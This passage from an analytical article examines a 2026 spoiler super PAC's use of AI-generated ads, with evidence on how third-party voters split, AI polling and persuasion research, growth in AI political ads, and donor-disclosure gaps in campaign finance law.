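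Surveys are less useful for candidates who won fewer votes than Perot. In a national exit poll of 13,225 voters in 2000, only 264 supported Ralph Nader, the Green Party candidate, and gave a usable second choice. Herron and Lewis (2006), in *Did Ralph Nader Spoil a Gore Presidency?*, instead used records of 2.95 million ballots from ten Florida counties, including 48,238 cast for Nader.

The records showed each voter's choice in every race on the ballot. Herron and Lewis used the votes for other offices to place groups of voters on a scale from Democratic to Republican. They assumed that Nader's voters would have split between Al Gore and George W. Bush the same way as other voters at the same point on the scale. They estimated that if all of Nader's voters had still voted, at most 60% would have chosen Gore and at least 40% Bush. Two simpler methods put Gore's share at 61% and 57.5%.

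Nader received 97,488 votes in Florida in 2000, and Bush won the state by 537. Without Nader in the race, Gore would have needed to beat Bush among Nader's voters by only a little more than half a percentage point to win the state. His estimated lead among them was about 20 points. But with a more typical margin in Florida, the same voters would not have changed the result.

Herron and Lewis also wrote that James Harris of the Socialist Workers Party took enough votes from Gore to change the result, because his 562 votes exceeded Bush's margin. Treating StarkFreedom's target as sufficient is the same mistake. Harris would have changed the result only if Gore's share of his voters had exceeded Bush's by almost 96 points. On the ballots that Herron and Lewis studied, 26% of Harris's voters chose the Democrat in Florida's Senate race, 10% chose the Republican, and most of the others left that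 race blank or voted for a minor candidate.

The same Senate race gives some evidence about the two parties that StarkFreedom supported. Neither party had a Senate candidate on the ballot, so people who voted for their presidential candidates had to choose someone else or skip the race. Among 6,791 Libertarian presidential voters, 30% chose the Republican and 30% chose the Democrat. Among 559 Constitution Party voters, 39% chose the Republican and 16% chose the Democrat. These counties leaned Democratic, so the Libertarian voters were somewhat more Republican than their neighbors. But their even split does not support the idea that Libertarian candidates take votes mainly from Republicans.

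More recent evidence is mixed. In *Did Gary Johnson and Jill Stein Cost Hillary Clinton the Presidency?*, Devine and Kopko (2021) applied Lacy and Burden's method to a 2016 national survey and checked whether respondents had a record of voting. They estimated that most supporters of Johnson and of Jill Stein, the Green candidate, would not have voted if their preferred candidate had not run. Most of Johnson's other supporters would have chosen Trump. Devine and Kopko concluded that the two candidates had not cost Clinton the presidency.

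A CBS analysis of exit polls also found that most third-party voters in 2016 said they would not have voted in a two-way race, according to Washington Monthly, but 25% said they would have chosen Clinton and 15% Trump. These figures combine supporters of different candidates, and Stein's voters probably leaned toward Clinton. However, Johnson received about three times as many votes as Stein, so Stein's voters may not explain the whole difference from Devine and Kopko's result. The results may also differ because the exit polls asked people how they would have voted, while Devine and Kopko used a model to predict this from people's opinions.

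| Voters | Republican | Democrat | Neither | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perot, 1992 | 36% | 44% | 20% | Survey model, Lacy and Burden |
| Nader in Florida, 2000 | At least 40% | At most 60% | Not measured | Ballot records, Herron and Lewis |
| Libertarian in Florida, 2000 | 30% | 30% | 40% | Votes in the Senate race, Herron and Lewis |
| Constitution Party in Florida, 2000 | 39% | 16% | About 45% | Votes in the Senate race, Herron and Lewis |
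| Third-party voters, 2016 | 15% | 25% | Most | Exit poll, Washington Monthly |

Estimates of how many third-party voters would have stayed home without their candidate range from about a fifth of Perot's voters to a third of Nader's in the 2000 exit poll and more than half of third-party voters in 2016. Herron and Lewis doubted the Nader figure because his supporters voted in the other races on the ballot about as often as everyone else. But some of them may have gone to the polls only because Nader was running, and then voted in the other races too.

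A voter who turns out for other races but leaves the Senate line blank counts the same in the formula as one who stays home. Many of the Florida voters in the "neither" column chose another minor candidate, which also helps neither major party.

If Laplante's voters were like Florida's Constitution Party voters, the share who would otherwise vote Republican would be 23 points larger than the share who would otherwise vote Democratic. With 2% of the vote, he could then reverse the result only if the margin was less than half a point. With 4%, the margin would have to be less than one point. A Libertarian whose voters would otherwise split evenly between the two parties could not change the result, no matter how many votes the candidate won.

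These averages may be too low for StarkFreedom, since the Florida figures are more than 25 years old and ads aimed at unhappy Republicans could attract more of them than a minor party usually does. But a third-party vote of 2% or 3% would defeat Sununu, as Day predicted, only if the race were very close or those voters overwhelmingly preferred Sununu to Pappas.

### Polls and better evidence

Polls often overstate support for small candidates. Good Authority's *5 things you need to know about how third party candidates did* (2016) noted that Johnson and Stein fell short of expectations in 2016. Some people name a third-party candidate months before an election to show that they are unhappy, then vote for a major party or do not vote at all. Careless answers also distort results more for small candidates. If one respondent in a hundred mistakenly picks a candidate with 2% support, that candidate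 can appear to have 3%.

Polls can also omit small candidates. The 2016 American Research Group poll did not offer Day or Chabot as choices, although together they later won 4.1% of the vote.

Even a poll that measures a small candidate's support correctly may include too few of his supporters to show their second choices. The September 2026 Rasmussen poll had only about 20 Laplante supporters. If 70% of a candidate's voters would otherwise choose one of the two major parties, a pollster would need to survey about 750 of the candidate's voters to measure the gap between the Republican and Democratic shares to within 6 points. For a candidate with 2.4% of the vote, Day's share in 2016, that would mean surveying roughly 31,000 people.

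Researchers could combine several surveys to reach that number. They would need to ask supporters of minor candidates what they would do if their candidate were not running, with not voting as an option. They could then check public voting records to see who had turned out. The 1992 exit poll asked Perot voters about their second choice, and Split Ticket's *Examining Ross Perot’s Impact on the 1992 Presidential Election Results* (2023) used the answers to estimate his effect.

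Ranked ballots would show voters' second choices without a survey. Voters rank the candidates, and if their first choice is eliminated, their vote goes to their next choice. Maine voters adopted this system for statewide elections in 2016, according to FairVote's *Non-Majority Outcomes in Senate Races and Presidential Contests*. But the rankings do not show who would have stayed home without a third-party candidate. Ranked voting also makes it safer to put a minor candidate first, so minor candidates may attract people who would have voted for a major party under plurality voting.

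New Hampshire's 2016 Senate election did not use ranked ballots. Records like Florida's could at least show how many of Day's voters supported Republicans for other offices, but town totals do not show which votes were on the same ballot.

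## What AI did for the group and whether AI-made ads change votes

The day after the launch, Griffiths reported that StarkFreedom planned to use AI for research, polling, legal drafting, campaign content and digital operations. Of these, only the campaign content has produced visible results. By mid-October the group had digital ads for at least three states, and AI had generated many of its ads, according to Raw Story.

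| Planned use | What news coverage confirms |
|---|---|
| Campaign content | Ads for New Hampshire, Texas and South Carolina; AI generated many of the group's ads |
| Legal drafting | Day used AI to help prepare the briefs in his ballot lawsuit, before the group existed |
| Digital operations | The group used digital ads, but no account explains what AI did to place or target them |
| Polling | No known poll by the group; Day cited Rasmussen's |
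| Research | No known findings by the group |

The lawsuit, in which Day won a court order without a lawyer, is the best evidence that AI saved him money. But it was his own case, so he was well placed to notice if a brief misstated the facts. The lawsuit is weak evidence of how well AI would handle polling or advertising in states where Day had never run.

### Whether AI was running the group

Griffiths wrote that the group would largely use AI to do its work, which is a weaker claim than the article's headline, where AI was "running" the super PAC. An organization can use AI for nearly all its writing and still leave every decision to people.

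Day appears to have made the main decisions. He launched the group with his wife, endorsed Laplante, asked his supporters to switch, and explained the strategy to reporters. No known account describes an AI model choosing a state or releasing an ad without a person's approval, but none identifies who approved each ad.

StarkFreedom could have chosen its states without AI. Forecasters publish ratings of competitive Senate races and election officials publish candidates' names, so a person would need no more than an afternoon to list the close races with a Libertarian or Constitution Party nominee. AI might have helped rank those races, for example by comparing past third-party votes with past margins, but StarkFreedom is not known to have published such a ranking.

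Federal law requires a super PAC to have a treasurer who signs its reports and is responsible for their accuracy. AI could draft these reports but could not take on that responsibility. News coverage does not name StarkFreedom's treasurer.

Other campaigns were already using AI for similar jobs. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025) lists companies selling AI tools that write fundraising emails, generate social media ads, collect donor data and compile files on candidates. By 2026 most campaign consultants used AI at work, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. StarkFreedom was unusual in advertising its reliance on AI and in using it for a spoiler campaign.

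### The ads in three states

The South Carolina ads criticized Republican Senator Darline Graham for voting for war and promoted the Libertarian Kasie Whitener. The Texas ads called Ken Paxton a "mouthpiece for DC" and presented Ted Brown as the alternative. In New Hampshire, the group attacked Sununu over the Wall Street bailout.

Day needed ads that would appeal to Republicans without attracting many Democrats. The Texas message seems to do this best, because a conservative who distrusts Washington might dislike hearing that Paxton speaks for it. The antiwar message is riskier because, while it could win over Republicans unhappy about the war in Iran, many Democrats opposed the war too and might also have switched to Whitener.

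Raw Story's description of the New Hampshire ads attacking Sununu does not mention Laplante. If the ads left him out, they gave Republicans angry about the bailout no reason to vote for him instead of voting for Pappas or leaving the ballot blank.

It is unclear which of these ads AI made, or how much of each. Researchers who track political ads have found AI used for everything from realistic fake videos of politicians to small visual improvements, according to Salon's *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026). Some of the ads they tracked had AI-generated crowds or constituents. An ad from Chip Keating, a Republican candidate for governor of Oklahoma, disclosed that it used AI but not how. No known report describes a fake video of a politician in StarkFreedom's ads.

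### How AI can stand in for a poll

The group did not explain what it meant by AI polling. It could have used AI to write questions, interview people by phone or summarize their answers. It could also have asked a language model to imitate respondents instead of surveying people, a method researchers call silicon sampling.

To do this, a researcher gives a language model a description of a person, such as a 58-year-old conservative in Nashua who owns a small business, and asks how that person would vote. The model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, so its answer reflects patterns in the text it learned from, including what similar people have written and what surveys have found about them. The researcher repeats the question with thousands of descriptions that together match the makeup of the electorate, then counts the answers.

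Language models can simulate voters' answers to familiar questions surprisingly well. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave the language model GPT-3 descriptions of real participants in national election surveys. The model's simulated votes closely matched how those people had voted. But the choice was between major-party candidates, which party and ideology usually predict well.

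*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), by James Bisbee and colleagues, reports more serious problems. The researchers had ChatGPT imitate survey participants rating social and political groups. Its average ratings were close to the real ones, but its answers varied too little from person to person. In 48% of comparisons, the relationship between traits such as age or party and the ratings differed significantly from the one in the real survey, and in about a third of those cases it ran in the opposite direction. The same instructions also produced different results a few months later.

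Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, especially with better information about the people they imitate. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave the interviews to a language model. They reported that the model predicted participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. That is a strong result, but it depended on roughly 2,000 hours of interviews.

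StarkFreedom needed to know what a few thousand Laplante supporters would do if he were not running, which is a harder question than most. A model can produce 750 imaginary Laplante voters in minutes, enough to make the sampling error look small. But if the model treats Constitution Party supporters as simply very conservative Republicans, most of the 750 will choose Sununu, and generating 75,000 more would only repeat that assumption. A survey of real Laplante supporters might find that many had stopped voting Republican years ago.

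AI could still have saved StarkFreedom money on work that does not depend on guessing voters' answers, such as drafting ten versions of a question or sorting thousands of written comments by topic. The group would then have needed real respondents only for the most important questions.

### The Independent Center's search for winnable districts

The Independent Center used AI differently, to find places where independents could win. Its tool, built by an outside partner, monitored what people were discussing in real time, according to Michigan Public. The center's Adam Brandon said a poll captures people's views only when they answer, while the AI could follow those views as they changed.

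Brett Loyd, who oversaw the center's polling, looked for districts with low turnout, many independents and many younger voters. He wanted places where people were voting for a party while "plugging their nose." He did not think an evenly divided district was necessarily a good target, because its voters might be loyal to the two parties and the seat might change hands only when turnout changed. The search produced 40 House seats.

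The center also used AI to search LinkedIn for potential candidates with suitable careers and volunteer work, and to look for local news about people who did not promote themselves. In one case the tool recommended that a candidate run in the neighboring district, half an hour away, because it was a better match. The center planned to have about ten candidates in place by spring 2026 and to win at least half of those races.

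StarkFreedom had fewer decisions for AI to improve than the center did. The center could use AI to choose among hundreds of districts and thousands of possible candidates, so a better search could have made a large difference. StarkFreedom's candidates were already on the ballot and running statewide, so most of the possible benefit was in cheaper ads and better targeting.

The center's goal was also easier to check, because its candidates would either win seats or not, while nobody can observe how an election would have gone without a spoiler. But no new independent had won a House seat in 35 years, so winning five would have been extraordinary. Michigan Public's report appeared in 2025, before the center had its candidates in place, so it doesn't cover how they fared in November.

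### What StarkFreedom's money could buy

Split evenly, StarkFreedom's pledge came to $312,500 a state. Outside groups had already spent about $50 million on the New Hampshire race by late September, according to *Outside groups are spending millions on races that could determine Senate control* (Rogers, 2026). One pro-Trump super PAC, No Going Back, had reserved $10 million in advertising there, which was 32 times that per-state share and four times StarkFreedom's national budget.

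By October 28, outside groups had reported spending $31.0 million against Pappas and $3.0 million for him, and $22.0 million against Sununu and $10.8 million for him, according to Semblen's *New Hampshire Senate 2026 ads* (2026). The total was at least $66.8 million, and StarkFreedom's even share would have been less than 0.5% of it.

Almost 80% of the outside money paid for attacks. Even if StarkFreedom had spent its entire share attacking Sununu, other groups would have spent about $70 attacking him for every dollar it spent. WinSenate, a pro-Pappas super PAC, alone spent $18.1 million against him. An ad introducing Laplante would have faced much less competition, since the major parties were not spending heavily to make him known. StarkFreedom's apparent focus on Sununu is therefore hard to understand, unless it also had pro-Laplante ads that Raw Story did not describe.

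The Texas Senate race was even more expensive. Campaigns and outside groups spent more than $112 million on ads there between September 8 and 27, according to *Dems Lag in Senate Ad Spending* (2026) by the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising. At that rate, they spent $312,500 about every 80 minutes.

These comparisons may understate StarkFreedom's strength, because digital ads can be cheap. If a thousand views cost $20, then $312,500 would buy about 15.6 million, or about 21 for each voter in an electorate the size of New Hampshire's in 2016. In Texas it would buy only about one per voter. If the group could identify a smaller audience, such as Republicans unhappy with Paxton, it could have shown them its ads more often.

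AI makes ads cheaper to produce but not cheaper to show. Fred Davis, a campaign ad maker, said that a scene that once cost about $2 million to film could now be generated for about $200,000, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). StarkFreedom probably wouldn't have paid for either, since even the AI version would have used almost two-thirds of a state's share of its budget.

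A small group saves less from AI than a large one because it would have made simpler ads anyway. If ordinary production had cost StarkFreedom $62,500 in each state, it would have had $250,000 per state left for showing the ads. Cutting the production cost to zero would have allowed 25% more views, which is useful, but the campaign would still have been small.

Speed may have been the greater advantage. Rick Wilson, a longtime ad maker, said in Straight Arrow's *The AI campaign season is here* that having to find people to appear in ads used to slow campaigns down. With AI, one person could write separate ads for Texas and South Carolina and revise both the same day. Day launched StarkFreedom six weeks before the election and then added states, so he had little time to find actors or hire crews.

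Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, also thought AI could help candidates with small budgets get attention they would otherwise miss, according to UA.News' *US campaigns spent over $137 million on AI ads* (2026). But their opponents can use the same tools, and if AI lets everyone make more ads, voters may find each one easier to ignore. New Hampshire voters were already getting many ads and mailers. Joe Sweeney, a Republican state representative and advertising consultant, told Rogers that campaigns were competing for "three seconds" of attention. One voter in Meredith came home from a week's vacation to more than a dozen political flyers and said she no longer looked at them.

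### From clicks to votes

Someone may click on an ad out of curiosity, or like the candidate more after seeing it, and still vote as planned. Clicks and improved opinions of a candidate are therefore only weak evidence that an ad changed votes.

The most encouraging figure for AI ads comes from a 2025 study, quoted by Straight Arrow, which found that ads created by AI got up to 19% more clicks than ads made by people or ads that AI had only modified. If 1,000 people saw an ad and ten of them would normally have clicked, a 19% increase would mean about two more clicks. The study covered advertising in general, not elections. A voter who clicks on an ad in October still has to remember the candidate in November and decide to vote for him, whereas a shopper can buy the product right away.

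The same study found that telling people AI had helped make an ad reduced its effectiveness by up to 31.5%. Disclosure could therefore erase the gain of up to 19%, though the two maximums may not apply to the same ad. StarkFreedom publicized its use of AI, but it is unclear whether its ads carried labels. Without a label, a voter who had never heard of the group would not have known that AI helped make the ad.

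A label may also lose its effect over time. Michelle Nelson, a professor at the University of Illinois who teaches about campaign advertising, told Straight Arrow that people may remember an image after forgetting the disclosure that came with it. Researchers call this the sleeper effect. The sleeper effect could help an attack ad, but it would do less for an ad that depends on voters remembering an unfamiliar name.

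Attention may not be enough to win an election. When Spencer Pratt ran for mayor of Los Angeles, an AI-generated video of him as Batman got more than 5 million views on X, and three others got between about 2 and 3 million each, but he lost. Many of the viewers could not vote in Los Angeles, and he might have done worse without the videos.

Randomized experiments offer better evidence, because they compare people who saw an ad with similar people who did not. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (2020), by Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck, reports on 59 experiments that tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign with 34,000 people. It found that seeing an ad changed a candidate's favorability by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The share intending to vote for the candidate changed by about 0.7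 percentage points, an effect too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Attack ads and positive ads had similar effects, as did ads shown early and late in the campaign.

Suppose a pro-Laplante ad had the same 0.7-point effect on everyone in an electorate of 750,000. It would add about 5,250 votes, roughly a third of the 15,000 needed to raise his share by two points. That would still be enough to overturn a Republican lead the size of Hassan's 1,017-vote margin, if the ad took at least 1,050 more votes from the Republican than from the Democrat. But the experiments measured people's intentions shortly after they watched an ad in a survey. People scrolling on a phone may skip the ad, and some who like it will forget it by Election Day.

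Ads may have larger effects for lesser-known candidates. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), by John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw, examined elections from 2000 to 2018 and found much larger effects in races below the presidency than in presidential races. One likely reason is that voters know less about candidates in lower races. Few Texans knew much about Ted Brown, so a single ad could change what they knew about him far more than what they knew about Paxton.

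However, voters who learn who Brown is may still decide that he cannot win, a problem that was smaller for the major-party candidates in those studies. None of these studies was designed to measure whether ads for a minor-party candidate take votes from one major party, so they do not test Day's main assumption.

### Chatbots are more persuasive, but StarkFreedom ran ads

AI can persuade people better when it talks with them. Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans discuss the 2024 presidential election with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They reported in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025) that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward Trump. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland,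 the chatbots moved opposing voters by around 10 points.

Someone who moves from 10 to 14 on such a scale still strongly prefers the same candidate, so a four-point change does not mean that 4% of voters switched sides. The researchers measured what people said after the conversation, not how they voted.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran larger experiments on political issues, with almost 77,000 people in Britain and 19 language models. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), they reported that conversations with a model changed opinions more than a written message from the same kind of model did. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

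These studies suggest that StarkFreedom may have chosen the less persuasive use of AI. A chatbot could ask a New Hampshire Republican what bothered him about Sununu and then explain Laplante's position on it, while a short ad gives every viewer the same message. But participants in the studies had agreed to have a conversation, and most people who see a political ad have not. StarkFreedom is not known to have used a chatbot to talk with voters, so the results cannot be applied directly to its ads.

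Day is not known to have run a randomized test of whether his ads changed votes, though he could have done so cheaply. New Hampshire publishes election results by town, so he could have shown the ads only in a randomly chosen half of the towns and compared the results. If Laplante did better in those towns and Sununu did worse by a similar amount, that would have been evidence that the ads moved votes from Sununu to Laplante. A drop in Pappas's share would have been a warning that the ads were attracting Democrats. Some ads would have reached people in the wrong towns and blurred the difference, but the results would still have been better evidence than clicks.

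### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

AI ads went from rare to common in a single election cycle. The Wesleyan Media Project found less than $50,000 in spending on them in 2024. By early September 2026, it had found at least 164 ads and just under $80 million in spending, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The latest estimate, reported in UA.News' *More than $187 million spent on AI political ads in the US*, is nearly 300 ads and more than $187 million.

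| Stage of the count | AI ads found | Spending | Republican share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early September | At least 164 | Just under $80 million | 83% |
| Through October 11 | 220 | $137 million | 88% |
| Latest estimate | Nearly 300 | At least $187 million | More than 90% |

By October, spending averaged about $620,000 per ad in the count, twice what StarkFreedom could have spent in each of its eight states. The figures include all spending on any ad that contains AI material, even an expensive television ad with one AI-generated handshake, so the $187 million is not what campaigns paid for AI.

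Researchers also miss many ads. The project looks for news reports about AI ads, searches for AI disclaimers, and has student coders watch for signs of AI. These methods detect an ad showing a famous politician in an absurd scene more easily than a cheap ad with a realistic narrator, so the count could easily have missed StarkFreedom's ads.

Of the 220 ads found by October 11, 27% carried an AI disclaimer, according to IBTimes UK. The true share may have been lower, because the researchers found some ads by searching for disclaimers. State laws seemed to make little difference. AI researcher Oren Etzioni analyzed the project's data and found that 29% of AI ads carried labels in states with laws on election deepfakes, compared with 32% in states without them. Some of those laws do not require labels on every AI ad, which may explain part of the result.

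Republicans used AI ads heavily, but Democrats used AI too. Schneier on Security reported that Higher Ground Labs, a progressive venture fund with a strong focus on AI, had invested $50 million since 2017. Startup Caucus, a Republican-aligned counterpart, had announced one $50,000 investment since 2022. Much of this technology is used to write emails, study donors or prepare research, and voters never see it in an ad. StarkFreedom's AI-generated ads were therefore unusual mainly because they targeted Republicans.

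After the election, Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, said in NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that many of the AI ads were too absurd to persuade people. He thought true stories from real people worked better. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist in Texas, said none of the AI ads had been memorable, though he thought they were useful for reinforcing a campaign's message.

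The losses of candidates who used AI ads do not prove these opinions right. Most of the spending supported Republicans in a year when Democrats regained control of Congress. Paxton lost after using several AI-generated attacks on his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, but he might have lost by more without them. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and did not see the ads.

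Researchers at New York University suggested that AI ads were probably better at getting supporters to vote or donate than at changing people's choice of candidate, according to UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026). If so, Day's plan would be less likely to work, because it depended on persuading people who would otherwise have voted Republican.

Its candidates also had more to lose from an ad that looked careless. Ryan Leverenz, a programmer in North Dallas, told NHPR how he reacts when a campaign shows him an AI ad: "I know you don't care about what you're working on." Voters who already know Paxton can dismiss a bad ad and keep their opinion of him, but an AI-generated ad could be the first thing many voters learn about Brown or Whitener.

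## Disclosure, secrecy and the law on spoiler campaigns

Federal law lets anyone promote one candidate in order to defeat another. A Texan who saw one of StarkFreedom's ads had a legal right to know who paid for it, but sponsors do not have to explain their motives. The rules concern who raises the money, who spends it and how soon the public finds out.

### What a super PAC must disclose

A super PAC must register with the FEC within ten days of raising or spending more than $1,000 in a year on federal elections. It then files regular reports of its spending and its donors, including the name, address, occupation and employer of each person who gave more than $200 that year.

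Independent expenditures have tighter deadlines. For most of the campaign, a group has 48 hours to report them once its spending on a race reaches $10,000. In the last 20 days it has 24 hours, and the threshold falls to $1,000. These reports show how much the group spent for or against each candidate, but not who gave it the money.

The ads must carry a "paid for by" notice with the group's name, a way to contact it and a statement that no candidate authorized the ad. Since 2023 this rule has clearly covered paid ads on websites and apps. A digital ad too small for the full notice can name the sponsor and link to the rest. A Texan who saw a properly labeled StarkFreedom ad could have read that StarkFreedom paid for it and that Ted Brown had not authorized it, but would have had to look up the group to learn that it wanted Democrats to win.

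An ad counts as coordinated if a candidate or party asks for it, helps shape it or discusses it in detail with the sponsor. Such an ad is a contribution, which a super PAC may not make. The ban also covers coordination with a candidate whom the ad helps indirectly. If Day had planned an attack on Paxton with James Talarico's campaign, the ad would have been an illegal contribution to Talarico even if it told people to vote for Brown. There is no known evidence that Day did this. Parties can still post their wishes on a public web page for friendly groups to read, because using public information does not by itself count as coordination.

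### How late groups hide their donors

A super PAC that reported quarterly in 2026 had three deadlines in the fall:

| Period covered | Report due | Before the November 3 election? |
|---|---|---|
| July 1 to September 30 | October 15 | Yes |
| October 1 to October 14 | October 22 | Yes |
| October 15 to November 23 | December 3 | No |

A group that started raising money on October 15 could spend for almost three weeks before the election and wait until a month after it to name its donors. Campaign finance lawyers call such a group a pop-up super PAC. Campaign Legal Center's *"Pop-up" Super PACs Game the System to Leave Voters in the Dark* counts 65 of them in the 2026 elections, including the primaries. Together they spent about $80 million before voters could learn who funded them.

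StarkFreedom launched on September 22, about three weeks too early to take full advantage of this gap. Any money it raised and spent by October 14 should have appeared in a report before the election, though news coverage has not mentioned one.

The Republican-funded group Lead Left shows how disclosure can come too late for voters. It registered on April 24, 2026, and spent more than $3.1 million promoting far-left candidates in Democratic primaries in Texas and Pennsylvania. Its report of June 20, after both primaries, showed that all its money came from Conservative Americans PAC, a Republican-aligned super PAC. That super PAC was funded by a nonprofit linked to Kevin McCarthy, the former Republican House speaker, according to IBTimes UK's *A McCarthy-Linked Nonprofit Quietly Bankrolled 'Liberal' Pop-Up PACs* (2026). The nonprofit does not have to name its donors, so the report linked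 the ads to Republicans without identifying the people who paid for them.

Nonprofits like this have become a major source of super PAC money. The Nation's *“Gray Money” Is Fueling a Bipartisan Arms Race for Control of Congress* (2026) reports that they gave super PACs and similar committees at least $642 million through late August 2026. They supplied nearly one in five dollars that super PACs received in the 2024 election, up from about one in 100 in 2012.

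A company can also hide a donor's identity. In Arizona's 2024 Senate race, a super PAC called Progressive Century Project spent nearly $600,000 opposing the Democrat, Ruben Gallego, and also supported the Green candidate (jaeger, 2026, *Anti-Gallrein Super PAC Completely Funded By Mystery LLC*). Its only reported donor was a Delaware company (jaeger, *The Clark Fork Group*). Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that the company may have been a front for someone else.

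The same problem arose after the 2026 election. Reports showed that at least $26 million behind a cluster of Democratic super PACs came from a nonprofit formed weeks earlier, but not who had funded the nonprofit, according to a New York Times story quoted in Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026). A watchdog group filed a federal complaint. The reports due on December 3 revealed many other late moves but not every donor, according to Political Wire's *Dark Money and Sly Tricks Were Everywhere* (2026), which also quotes the Times.

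Congress could close the first gap by requiring new super PACs to name their donors in the 24-hour reports. But voters would learn little if the only donor listed were a nonprofit that kept its own donors secret. The DISCLOSE Act, which Democrats first introduced in 2010, would require politically active nonprofits to name their large donors. It passed the House that year but fell one vote short of the 60 it needed to advance in the Senate, and it has never become law.

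### Our Heritage Matters

The super PAC most like StarkFreedom in 2026 was Our Heritage Matters, which also attacked Republicans and promoted third-party candidates. It registered on October 15, the first day of the last reporting period, so it did not have to disclose its donors until December 3. By November 2 it had spent over $4.4 million supporting 25 third-party candidates and over $3.5 million opposing 35 Republicans, according to *Pop-Up Super PACs with Undisclosed Donors Spent Millions Days Before Midterms* (Cook, 2026). That was more than three times what Day had promised to spend.

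On its website, StarkFreedom wrote about defending "American culture, values, and traditions" and did not suggest that it might want Democrats to win. In one mailer, it called Juan Ciscomani, a Republican congressman from Arizona, "Mexican-born" and his Libertarian opponent a "true American," according to the Arizona Daily Star. None of the group's Arizona ads attacked a Democrat.

The group's spending and targets are documented, but who was behind it is not. A spokesman for Jay Feely, another Arizona Republican whom the group attacked, blamed Feely's Democratic opponent and "his Washington Democrat friends." The opponent's campaign declined to comment. Democrats benefited most from the ads, but that does not prove they paid for them. Gettys reports in *Republicans blindsided as mystery 'pop-up' ads knife them from the right* that a CNN investigation linked the group to Mike McCauley, a Salt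 Lake City accountant whose firm has worked with Republicans. Accountants keep books for many clients, so this link does not prove that Republicans paid for the ads. McCauley and the group did not respond to CNN.

CNN also linked McCauley to two nonprofits that ran similar messages. One of them, American Forge Coalition, criticized Feely and praised his Libertarian opponent but had not reported its activity to federal election officials, according to the Arizona Daily Star. Not reporting it may have been legal. A nonprofit must report an ad as an independent expenditure if it clearly urges people to vote for or against someone, but a mailer that criticizes one candidate and praises another without mentioning the vote can fall outside that rule.

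The final report does not always reveal where a group's money originally came from. In 2024 a group called Save Western Culture sent texts insulting Ciscomani's immigrant background. Its filings listed its source of money as another group, Stop China Now, which had given it $1.6 million. Two years later, Save Western Culture had dissolved, and nobody had publicly established who funded Stop China Now.

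### Both parties' spoilers in Ohio

Ohio's Senate race between the Democrat Sherrod Brown and the Republican Jon Husted attracted spoiler campaigns from both sides. StarkFreedom planned to support the Libertarian nominee, Bill Redpath, whom Buckeye Freedom PAC also backed.

The Ohio Democratic Party was less direct. It sent voters a mailer calling Redpath a "dangerous" "MAGA" candidate who wanted smaller government and supported gun rights "no matter what," according to WVXU's *Ohio Democrats fund mailer promoting Libertarian candidate while Republicans fund Socialist* (2026). Much of this would sound like praise to a conservative reader. Redpath said he did not support Trump but that the rest was mostly accurate. He suspected the mailer was meant to attract Trump supporters who disliked Husted. The party declined to comment.

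The mailer named the Ohio Democratic Party as its funder, but voters had to work out why Democrats would advertise a Libertarian's conservative positions. StarkFreedom, by contrast, stated its aim publicly, but its donors are not publicly known.

On the other side, Enough Promises Ohio promoted Greg Levy, a socialist running as an independent. It registered on September 29 and had spent more than $1.58 million by late October. Its paperwork contains clues to who was behind it, including payments of more than $397,000 in early October to a new company, Seven Farms, for mailers and postage. According to *Mailers promoting a socialist candidate in Ohio's U.S. Senate race have links* (Smyth, 2026), Seven Farms shared a business suite with a mail firm run by Big Dog Strategies, which advised Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc. Big Dog also managed Republican Bernie Moreno's successful Senate campaign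 against Brown in 2024.

The shared address is good evidence that Republican consultants did the work, but it does not show who paid them. Neither Big Dog nor Enough Promises answered the Associated Press's questions. Enough Promises did not yet have to name its donors when Smyth's article appeared on October 12. But it was already paying vendors, so it had to report donations received by October 14 in the filing due on October 22. It had formed too early to keep all its donors secret until after the election.

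Levy said the mailers falsely impersonated his campaign and called them a racist caricature, according to Common Dreams. He was considering legal action. The fonts and colors resembled those in his own campaign materials, and he objected that voters might think the message came from him. The mailers did quote or echo positions he really held, including support for transgender rights and ending what he called a war on Black America.

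### The second Dan Sullivan

The alleged scheme in Alaska was to put new candidates on the ballot rather than advertise existing ones. Dan J. Sullivan, a retired teacher and longtime supporter of Democrats, ran as a Republican against the incumbent, Dan S. Sullivan. Republicans accused Democrats of planting him to confuse voters. Mary Peltola, the Democratic candidate, stood to gain.

Shortly before the election, the New York Times published an investigation, reprinted by The Irish Times, that described an operation called the "ballot composition project." The reporters interviewed 12 people who took part in the plan, were told of it or were asked to run. They also obtained dozens of text messages in which Peltola campaign aides and officials of the Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, discussed the effort for months. In one, a senior Peltola aide worried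 that "our friend in the state is being noticed."

The most serious details came from Elisa Rios, Peltola's former campaign manager, whom the campaign had fired in August. She identified the friend as Jerid Kurtz, a Democratic operative who used false names. She said Kurtz had found Sullivan and reported that Sullivan was willing to run if it would help Peltola. Another person confirmed that Kurtz had called the campaign from Sullivan's village just before Sullivan filed.

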